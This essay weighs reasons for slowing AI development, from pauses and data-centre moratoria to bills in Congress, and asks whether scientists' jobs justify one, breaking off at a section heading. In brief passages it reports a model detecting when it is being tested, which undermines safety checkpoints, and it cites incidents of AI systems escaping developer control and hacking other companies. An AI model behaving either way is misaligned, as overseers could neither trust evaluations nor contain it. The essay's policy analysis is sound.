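# Reasons for slowing AI development, and whether protecting scientists' jobs is one of them

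## What does it mean to slow AI, and what must a reason for it show?

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to solve research problems that scientists work on for a living. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank Institute for Progress, says that AI now regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics, and some scientists fear for their profession. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday that September. In November, Anthropic, one of the four, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). People who want AI to slow give different reasons, from lost jobs to human extinction, and a measure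 that addresses one of these worries may do nothing about another.

### What a slowdown would slow

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Most proposals aim at frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Companies build these in stages. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find better methods. The company then pretrains the model on a vast body of data, using a data centre full of specialised chips. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, and it gives the model its basic abilities. The company then trains the model further, tests it and releases it, and customers start using it. A government, or the company itself, could delay any of these steps.

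It matters whether a slowdown applies to building new models or to using existing ones. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people would go on using the present ones as before. A halt to training would therefore protect only the scientific work that later models would have taken over, because the models that already do part of a scientist's job would remain in use.

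Delaying a model's release has a different effect. Suppose a company finishes a model and keeps it from the public for six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as "pacing", the industry's word for a slowdown, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. The delay still gives six more months to someone who fears competition from AI at work, but it does much less for someone who fears that the company will lose control of the model, since the model already exists and its makers may already be using it.

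Limits on data-centre building or chips act at an earlier stage of AI development. With less computing power, companies can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. 80,000 Hours compare this to rationing a car's fuel, which holds the speed down until engineers build a more efficient engine.

A university that forbids students to use AI in a thesis changes who uses an existing model and for what, while the company trains the next one on schedule. A limit on use could slow development only by costing AI companies so much revenue that they cut their budgets, and a single university is far too small a customer for that. The rule may still be a good one. It is a targeted remedy, meaning a measure, such as income support or research funding, that is aimed at one harm and does not change the pace of AI development.

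The boundary of what counts as slowing AI is not perfectly sharp. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes a general loss of speed, as when funding falls, but also moving people and money from riskier lines of AI research to safer ones, and halting particular categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Shifting effort to safer research need not reduce the total amount of AI research, so it would probably sacrifice the least of these options.

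### Forms of pause

A pause is a slowdown that stops a specified kind of AI development for a set period or until some condition is met. Much of the argument about how to design one goes back to 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed on what "pause" meant. The writer Scott Alexander sorted their positions into five groups.

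The simple pause, proposed in the letter itself, meant stopping for six months and then carrying on. Nobody in the debate defended it. Companies would probably have spent those months preparing their next training run. Chips would have kept improving, so companies could have caught up in one jump when the pause ended, whereas gradual progress would have let researchers find faults in simpler systems first. The debaters called this stored-up jump a compute overhang. Any company or country that ignored the pause would also have gained on those that kept it.

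Supporters of a surgical pause would time it more carefully. Research on alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on. So the best time to pause is just before dangerous models arrive, for slightly less time than one's lead over competitors. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for almost two years. A leading company could even do this alone, but it may not know how close dangerous models are or how long its lead is.

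A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency, similar to the US drug regulator, that can examine frontier models. The agency would let small or familiar systems through quickly. Alexander thought such regulators stop bad products but predictably stop or delay many good ones too.

A total stop has no end date. Its supporters expect that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its examiners or do harm even during testing, so no agency would be enough. They have to explain what happens when other countries carry on, and when better methods and cheaper computers eventually let a small group train a dangerous model unnoticed. The remaining debaters opposed a pause because they thought alignment research was going well or that a pause would give China the lead. One participant, Matthew Barnett, also warned that temporary moratoria sometimes become permanent, citing the ban on above-ground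 nuclear tests.

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to repair these older ones. The "hardwired" pause, which two of its designers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would last perhaps ten years and be enforced by having factories make only chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The safety checkpoints that 80,000 Hours describe resemble a regulatory pause with a trigger. A company stops when its model reaches a dangerous level of capability and resumes when it can show that it has the model under control. The weakness of these checkpoints is the quality of that evidence, since OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

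Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Among other measures, he proposes a speed limit that would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Such a limit would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems did much less of the work of building AI.

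### Four tests

An argument for slowing AI, whether to protect jobs or survival, holds only if four things are true. The harm it aims to prevent must be real and large. A slowdown must reduce that harm. There must be no targeted remedy that would reduce it with fewer drawbacks. Finally, the gain must outweigh what people lose by getting AI's benefits later or not at all.

"Large" has to mean large in expectation, with severity weighted by probability, because otherwise an unlikely catastrophe would never count. People argue about this part most.

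Too little attention goes to whether a slowdown would reduce the harm. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of several measures, using a model of AI progress that he and colleagues built at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, during which research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, on generous assumptions about how early and how widely it applies, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. If the figures are roughly right, the waiting period would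 give scientists only a few more months before their work could be automated.

Slowing AI only delays many of its harms. Delay helps if somebody uses the time, for instance to find a better safety method or pass a law, or if workers retire before the harm reaches them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this complaint about the companies' pauses in the summer of 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing.

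The comparison with remedies and costs is easier to see in symbols. Let *H* be the expected harm if AI continues at its present pace, *s* the share of it that a slowdown would remove, and *C* the cost of delay. Taken alone, the slowdown is worth having only if

*sH* > *C*.

Now suppose that a targeted remedy costing *R* would remove a share *r* of the same harm. The slowdown is the better choice of the two only if

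*sH* − *C* > *rH* − *R*.

If society can have both, and the slowdown removes the same share of whatever harm the remedy leaves behind, the slowdown has to earn its cost on the remainder:

*s*(1 − *r*)*H* > *C*.

If a remedy deals with nine tenths of the harm, the benefit of a slowdown falls to a tenth of what it was, however large *H* is. This is likely to matter for lost income, which money can replace, but it matters much less for extinction.

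Nobody has good values for these quantities. The formula also covers only a single reason, whereas one slowdown may serve several aims while society bears *C* only once. A reason that could never justify a slowdown alone might therefore add to a case that rests mostly on other reasons. The claim that keeping scientists in work would justify slowing AI is stronger than the claim that it would be a welcome side effect.

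Fist and colleagues propose a similar but stricter list for government action on automated AI research. They would target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, impose little burden in case the risk proves small, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They also want to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or building a regulator that others could misuse. Those last two dangers also belong in *C*, because a slowdown can do harm by slowing the wrong companies or countries, as well as by postponing benefits.

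### Aaronson's four questions

Some reasons fail before anyone has to estimate anything. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety, put four questions to the signatories of the 2023 letter. In substance, Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked:

1. Would your reason have applied to practically any new technology, such as the printing press, radio or the internet?
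2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would we ever know that it was safe to resume, or that pausing had become the greater risk?
4. Were you, until last week, ridiculing GPT as unimpressive? If so, how can it now be so dangerous?

Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can answer all four questions. Aaronson gave answers on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for a complete shutdown until researchers solve alignment. On this view, AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. A six-month pause is far too short, but better than nothing. It will be safe to resume when we understand these systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad. GPT-4 is frightening because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson thought the position's conclusions followed from its premises, but he did not accept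 it because he found too many gaps in the story that leads from the next training run to everyone's death.

Aaronson thought many signatories could not give these answers because they had played down GPT's abilities and mocked predictions of an AI apocalypse. They could still argue that the consequences were unknown and that bad people would misuse the technology, but the same was true of the printing press. He wrote that he would be less confused if they argued openly that the press should have been paused to avert Europe's religious wars. A colleague told him he had signed because GPT-4 had made academics' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months. Aaronson observed that the six-month pause was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. Such a pause would suit scientists, but it would protect the relevance of their research rather than their jobs.

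A person can answer the questions without expecting extinction. Alexis Hunt, a reader who replied beneath Aaronson's essay, accepted that the same reasoning applied to any technology with known dangers, proposed a pause of eighteen months because legislators need a deadline they can meet, and would resume development once regulation dealt with those dangers. These answers are consistent, though one can doubt that governments would manage such regulation, as Hunt did of the United States.

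The printing-press question is also weaker than it may seem, because it exposes reasons that would apply to everything but does not show that restraint is unheard of. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and early work on recombinant DNA, where the researchers themselves organised a moratorium. Some of this restraint did terrible harm. By her account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. An advocate of slowing AI therefore needs to name the feature that makes AI more like recombinant DNA than like the printing press.

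The harder question in practice is perhaps what would end the pause. Anthropic says it will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software developer objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can judge when the work is done.

### Travel agents and online booking

Suppose someone in 2000 had proposed slowing online booking to protect American travel agents. The agents were in fact harmed, and nearly half their jobs disappeared in about a decade. Alderson, in a blog post on what software engineers might learn from the trade, counts 124,000 agents in 2000 and 65,000 in 2012. An Associated Press photo caption in the Coeur d'Alene Press (2013) gives a fall from 142,000 to 76,000 in the ten years to 2010. Median pay for the occupation was $50,160 in 2025, according to the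 US Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, the 59,000 jobs lost in Alderson's count would have paid about $3 billion a year. The agents' actual loss was smaller, because those who found other work earned some pay from it.

A slowdown would have prevented only part of this. Airlines had already cut their commissions sharply in 1995, and commissions had brought in 60% of the average agent's revenue. Alderson finds it hard to say how much of that was due to online booking.

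The speed of the decline also matters. The Bureau expects about 5,900 openings a year for travel agents, an occupation of 61,500, mostly because people retire or move to other work. That is a turnover of nearly 10% a year, while Alderson's figures imply that the occupation shrank by about 5% a year. If turnover in the 2000s was similar to today's, the trade could in principle have halved with few dismissals, by hiring fewer people. In practice the decline was more disruptive, as thousands of agencies closed outright. But the case for delay would have been much stronger if the same fall had taken two years, and Alderson doubts that software engineers will get the decade that travel agents had.

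Replacing the agents' lost wages in full would have cost $3 billion a year, or about $9 for each person in the United States. If online booking was worth more than that to the average resident, as seems very likely, paying the agents would have been better than holding the technology back.

All this assumes that a government could have slowed online booking and nothing else. In *How the internet rewired work*, Sigelman writes that the internet destroyed few jobs overall and "slipped inside almost every job", so slowing the whole internet to protect travel agents would have held back its uses in other jobs too. A frontier model is more like the internet than a booking site in this respect, because the model that proves theorems also writes software. Anyone who would delay it to protect mathematicians has to count what everybody else would lose.

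## Which reasons do calls for a slowdown give?

Campaigners for slower AI mostly don't argue for protecting a single occupation. Several of their best-known texts mention jobs, but only one, a bill in the US Congress, would make policies against job loss a condition for lifting the restriction it imposes. None of the texts gives protecting scientists' jobs as a reason.

People also mean different things when they worry about jobs. Someone who loses a job loses an income, which money can replace, and may also lose fulfilling work, which is harder to replace. Economic obsolescence is a broader worry. If AI could do whatever employers now pay people to do, nobody would need human workers, and people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. They might then have trouble securing even the money to replace their lost income.

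### Fulfilling work and the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) started the argument over a six-month pause. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and more than 31,000 people have signed its letter. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly.

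The signatories gave their reasons as four questions, asking whether to let machines spread propaganda on a vast scale, whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. They did not answer these questions directly, but said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, so part of their objection is about who decides. Someone could therefore have signed while being content to see every job automated after a democratic vote.

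The words "including the fulfilling ones" suggest that the signatories cared about more than wages. They seem to have thought that some jobs are worth keeping for the sake of the people who do them. Scientific research is plausibly one of these, but the letter names no occupation.

The worry about jobs had little influence on what the signatories wanted to do with the six months. They wanted companies and independent experts to write shared safety protocols while policymakers set up regulators, auditing, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The last item on the list, and the only one that concerns work, was institutions with enough resources to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause. Such institutions would be a targeted remedy, because they would help people through the loss of their jobs. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter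 that the letter's key message was "Our societies need time to adapt", and again listed economic harms last among the things to address in that time.

In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, the economist Avi Goldfarb (2024) tries to restate the letter in economic terms. He asks, among other things, whether AI will greatly improve productivity and, if it does, which forces will dominate in shaping inequality. These are useful questions about income, but answering them would not settle whether to regret the loss of a fulfilling job that paid badly.

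### Economic obsolescence

The Future of Life Institute's second well-known call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, dates from October 2025, and at least 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

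Work comes up only in a paragraph of context above the statement, where the institute lists concerns that range from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through losses of freedom and dignity to national security and possible extinction. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, has a similar list that begins with "economic displacement". The institute does not seem to treat the difference between the two terms as important, though displacement can happen to one worker at a time and obsolescence would affect people as a whole.

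Neither condition for lifting the ban is about work. Jobs could still affect the second condition, because people who feared for their livelihoods might not support lifting the ban. The first condition mentions scientists only as the people who would have to agree that superintelligence was safe. Even a completely successful ban would do little to protect their jobs in the near term, because an AI system can take over much of a chemist's or mathematician's work long before it outperforms everyone at nearly everything. The institute welcomes "innovative AI tools" in the same paragraph.

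PauseAI, an international campaign group, gives jobs more prominence. Its appeal for supporters, *AI is not just coming for your job*, opens with the threat to employment and lists lawyers, designers, radiologists, software engineers, teachers and several other occupations. Scientists are not on the list, though "every job that requires a screen" would include many of them. PauseAI then calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and raises AI systems that decide who gets a loan or a diagnosis, and the possibility of human extinction. It asks for a pause on the most dangerous systems until developers can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe.

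PauseAI also worries about what happens to a society whose former workers "no longer have a seat at the table". This concern is close to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as economies and states come to need people less. It matters more to the group than individual job losses, and PauseAI says it is not campaigning "to save any one job".

In the October 2024 version of its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty and an international agency whose approval would be required for large training runs. The pause would last until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control, so it might be permanent if the alignment problem has no solution. The proposal does not mention job loss, and it mentions inequality only once, as a reason to ban training on copyrighted material. PauseAI (2025) kept the aims of safety and democratic control but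 replaced the earlier reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems".

The 2024 proposal would also exempt narrow AI, and gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example. PauseAI lists radiologists among the threatened occupations, and they might well see this as the AI most likely to compete with them. A group that mainly wanted to preserve jobs would probably not have exempted it.

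### A data-centre bill with a condition about jobs

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has put the most emphasis on jobs as a reason to slow AI. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Sanders became probably the first member of Congress to support a national halt to data-centre construction, citing AI's effects on employment and on children's development. His concern at that point was largely income. He asked how people would survive without one if AI and robotics caused mass unemployment (Newser, *Sanders Calls for a Halt to AI Data Center Construction*).

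By February 2026, Sanders was warning of two dangers. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he predicted that AI would eliminate tens of millions of blue-collar and white-collar jobs, and added that some experts feared it would escape human control. He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity, but said these were not the only reasons for a moratorium.

In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including any site of more than 20 megawatts designed for very dense or liquid-cooled computing equipment. Its findings begin with ten warnings about AI, six of them about jobs. For example, Elon Musk predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and the chief executive of Ford expects half of US white-collar jobs to disappear within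 a decade. Only one warning gives a probability of human extinction from AI, which Geoffrey Hinton puts at 10 to 20%. The six warnings about jobs are fairly weak evidence on employment because they are mostly forecasts by wealthy executives, some of whom sell AI and benefit when people believe it is very capable.

The halt would last until Congress had passed laws that meet a list of conditions:

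- The federal government must approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers must benefit from AI's economic gains. This includes policies "to prevent job displacement" and a sharing of the AI companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They must have the consent of the communities affected, take no subsidies and create union jobs.

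The second condition is the clearest demand in any of these texts for job preservation, which means keeping people in paid work that AI could do, as an aim in itself. However, it is unclear what would satisfy the condition. A strict reading would make the moratorium permanent, because no law could ensure that nobody ever loses a job to AI, while a loose reading might require only a modest retraining programme. Congress would decide, because the moratorium ends only when a new law expressly terminates it.

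The same condition covers two of the worries about jobs. Sharing the companies' wealth would replace lost income. If Congress did that generously, the case for also preventing displacement would have to rest on fulfilling work or on the danger of obsolescence. The sponsors do not say which of these they have in mind. The required union jobs would be at new data centres, so they would not keep anyone in the job they have now.

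Like a halt to training, the bill would leave existing models in use, so they would continue to displace workers. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or build an AI that "destroys the planet".

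### The same halt on other grounds

People can support a moratorium on data centres for reasons other than Sanders's. In the same press release, his co-sponsor Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills, but not jobs. More than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, had asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, they were concerned about electricity bills and the climate.

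By October 2026, more than 500 organisations had joined the call. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece from a partner of Food & Water Watch, cites electricity prices, water, air pollution and AI safety as reasons for a moratorium.

In the spring, neither chamber was likely to advance the bill, according to the Associated Press story in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in November, and within two weeks a group of current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to call for the bill's passage. In Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Representative Chellie Pingree objects to rising costs, a strained grid, dirty air and water, and harm to health. Sanders still cites jobs as well, saying in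 a post-election statement reported in UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* that Americans do not want technology companies to damage the environment, take people's jobs and endanger humanity's future.

Another coalition asked that month for a moratorium on data centers, but only on public lands. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* lists the coalition's concerns as the legality of such projects, their demand for water and energy, and their effects on wildlife, tribal nations and nearby communities. A company that cannot build on federal land may build elsewhere, so the moratorium could satisfy the coalition while barely slowing AI.

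Sanders does not mention jobs in his argument for a different measure, a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justifies the bill by citing incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, and the risk of new bioweapons.

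This second bill might protect more jobs than the first. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower threshold than outperforming all humans at essentially everything. An AI system that could replace most office workers or most researchers would arguably meet it, in which case no company could legally develop or deploy the system. The sponsors defend the ban on safety grounds, so protecting jobs would be a side effect.

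### Trade unions

The calls for a slowdown described so far come not from trade unions but from campaign groups, politicians and AI researchers, who refer to unions as allies or beneficiaries. PauseAI wants to build coalitions with unions, and Sanders's bill would require union labour at new data centres.

Unions can also bargain over how an employer uses AI without taking a position on how fast AI should advance. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won limits on how Hollywood studios may use AI in writing scripts. Like a university's ban on using AI to write theses, these limits don't restrict the training of AI models.

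Similarly, in the *AI Open Letter*, AECJ, a group of Amazon employees that is not a union, objects to the company's "aggressive rollout" of AI. The employees say that Amazon is forcing them to use AI while investing in a future where it can discard them more easily. They fear losing work, and their complaint is about one employer's conduct.

Even when labour journalists ask about a slowdown, the answer may be about safety. People's World's *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?* reports that more than 37,000 job losses in the first nine months of 2025 were attributed directly to AI or related technological shifts. But Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner it interviews, argues that developers should have to prove their technology safe. None of this shows whether unions themselves want AI to slow, and the comparison below includes no unions.

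### The calls compared

| Date | Author | Measure sought | Stated grounds | Do jobs appear? | Do scientists' jobs appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, automation of jobs, replacement by AI, loss of control, undemocratic decisions | Yes, in one of four questions | No |
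| October 2024 | PauseAI, proposal | Global pause on training powerful general AI | Safety and democratic control | No | No |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security, extinction | As economic obsolescence, in the context only | No |
| December 2025 | Food & Water Watch and over 200 other groups | National data-centre moratorium | Electricity bills, climate | Not among the reported grounds | Not among the reported grounds |
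| March 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, data-centre bill | Halt to building AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Job loss, safety, civil rights, bills, environment | Yes, as a main ground and a condition | No |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development | Time for emerging risks, security and oversight | Not among the reasons for buying time | Not among the reasons for buying time |
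| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar, superintelligence bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until rules exist | Loss of control, bioweapons | No | No |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, essay | A slower, coordinated pace | Safety | – | – |
| November 2026 | Coalition of 115 groups | Data-centre moratorium on public lands | Legality, water, energy, wildlife, communities | Not among the reported grounds | Not among the reported grounds |
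| Undated | PauseAI, jobs campaign | Pause on the most dangerous AI until developers prove it safe | Job loss, unaccountable decisions, extinction | Yes, as the opening appeal | No |
| – | Leiden Declaration | – | Human understanding of science | – | – |

In the table, the grounds for the employees' letter come from the sentence that Reece (2026) quotes, and the measure comes from The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The rows for Amodei's essay and the Leiden Declaration are incomplete because both depend on arguments about safety and about human understanding that are too long for a table. The following count leaves them out.

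Of the other nine calls, one gives job loss as a main reason, alongside safety and the cost of electricity. In three, concerns about work are a secondary reason: the 2023 letter, the superintelligence statement and PauseAI's jobs campaign. Work is not among the stated or reported reasons for the remaining five. These proportions may not hold for calls in general, because the nine are prominent calls rather than a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and Sanders account for two each.

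The conditions for ending each restriction are perhaps more informative. In all three calls where jobs are a secondary concern, the restriction could end without making anyone's job safer. The 2023 pause would end after six months unless extended, and PauseAI would let development resume once developers had proved their systems safe. The superintelligence statement requires public support as well as safety. Only the data-centre bill would keep its restriction in place until there were policies against job displacement.

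None of the nine calls gives protecting scientists' jobs as a reason for a slowdown. The earlier calls may have left it out because few people in 2023 expected AI to be solving research problems within three years. That explanation fits the 2026 calls less well. The people who wrote those either did not think of scientists as workers in need of protection or did not expect the idea to move the public. Because the campaigns for a slowdown have not made the case for slowing AI to keep scientists in work, that case has to stand on its own merits.

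## Is AI taking work from scientists?

AI now does some research tasks that scientists used to do. Examples of scientists losing their jobs to it are much harder to find, and most of the worry is about jobs that may disappear later. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, has solved a few dozen of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he says he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. Slowing AI development might have given Alon a few more years of Erdős problems, but it would not have protected his job, because nobody was about to dismiss him.

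### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

AI's progress has been most visible in mathematics, partly because the work needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grows hardly faster than *n* itself, eventually staying below *n* to the power 1.01, or to any other fixed power greater than 1. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to find arrangements that exceed one such power.

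Nine mathematicians vouched for the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version of it. Timothy Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended the original proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, other mathematicians had substantially improved the result.

The model may have found a counterexample that no scientist was about to look for, in which case it didn't take work from anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author suggest in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that a specialist in algebraic number theory could probably have found the counterexample by looking for it. But most people expected the conjecture to be true, and nobody with the right expertise had a reason to look.

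The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August were closer to problems that people were making progress on. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra produced the arguments, and the computation needed to find all ten would have cost customers about $2,000. That is roughly a week's pay for an American professor. The figure leaves out the wages of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts and, it seems, the cost of attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

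The model also translated each proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But this check doesn't show whether an idea is new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complain that two of the best results used recent ideas without proper citation. One, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Another, in a branch of algebra called group theory, combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording. The model seems to have finished work that people had begun on these two problems.

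Mathematicians still had work to do after the AI's proof of the group theory result. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, whose earlier work lay behind the result, quickly published a paper that simplified the proof and built on it. Thom says that the new concepts came from people working with the proof rather than from the AI.

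In September, OpenAI put far more resources into a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, exchanging millions of messages, took 88 hours to prove that it can, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. The institute considers the problem apparently solved but wants experts to review the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate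 matematice generate de un model AI*.

The fiercest dispute is about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem too. They allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent some $15 million on computing, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations. If that figure is right, AI was not a cheap substitute for mathematicians, because the same money could have paid 150 postdoctoral researchers for a year, assuming each costs $100,000.

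The results that followed took much less computing power. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

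Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A group of independent mathematicians who advised on the release stressed that they were not endorsing the results. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialty and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

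The release therefore created a lot of work for mathematicians, at least for now. It is less clear who will pay them for it, though OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences.

### How often AI succeeds

Companies choose which successes to announce, which can make their models look more reliable than they are. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A Google DeepMind experiment gives a better idea of the success rate. In May, its researchers reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In September, the research group Epoch AI published a fixed set of 68 such problems, which AI systems must attempt within a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the aim is to make such measurements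 more rigorous.

A low success rate may not reassure mathematicians much. A person who solved nine open Erdős problems in a few months would have an enviable career, and an AI company can try thousands of problems and keep the successful solutions.

Research that doesn't end in a proof seems to be harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to generalise from, and newer models may do better. Still, scientists who can hand over the engineering but have to judge the quality of the results have lost part of their job, though perhaps not the part that is hardest to replace.

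### Sciences that need experiments

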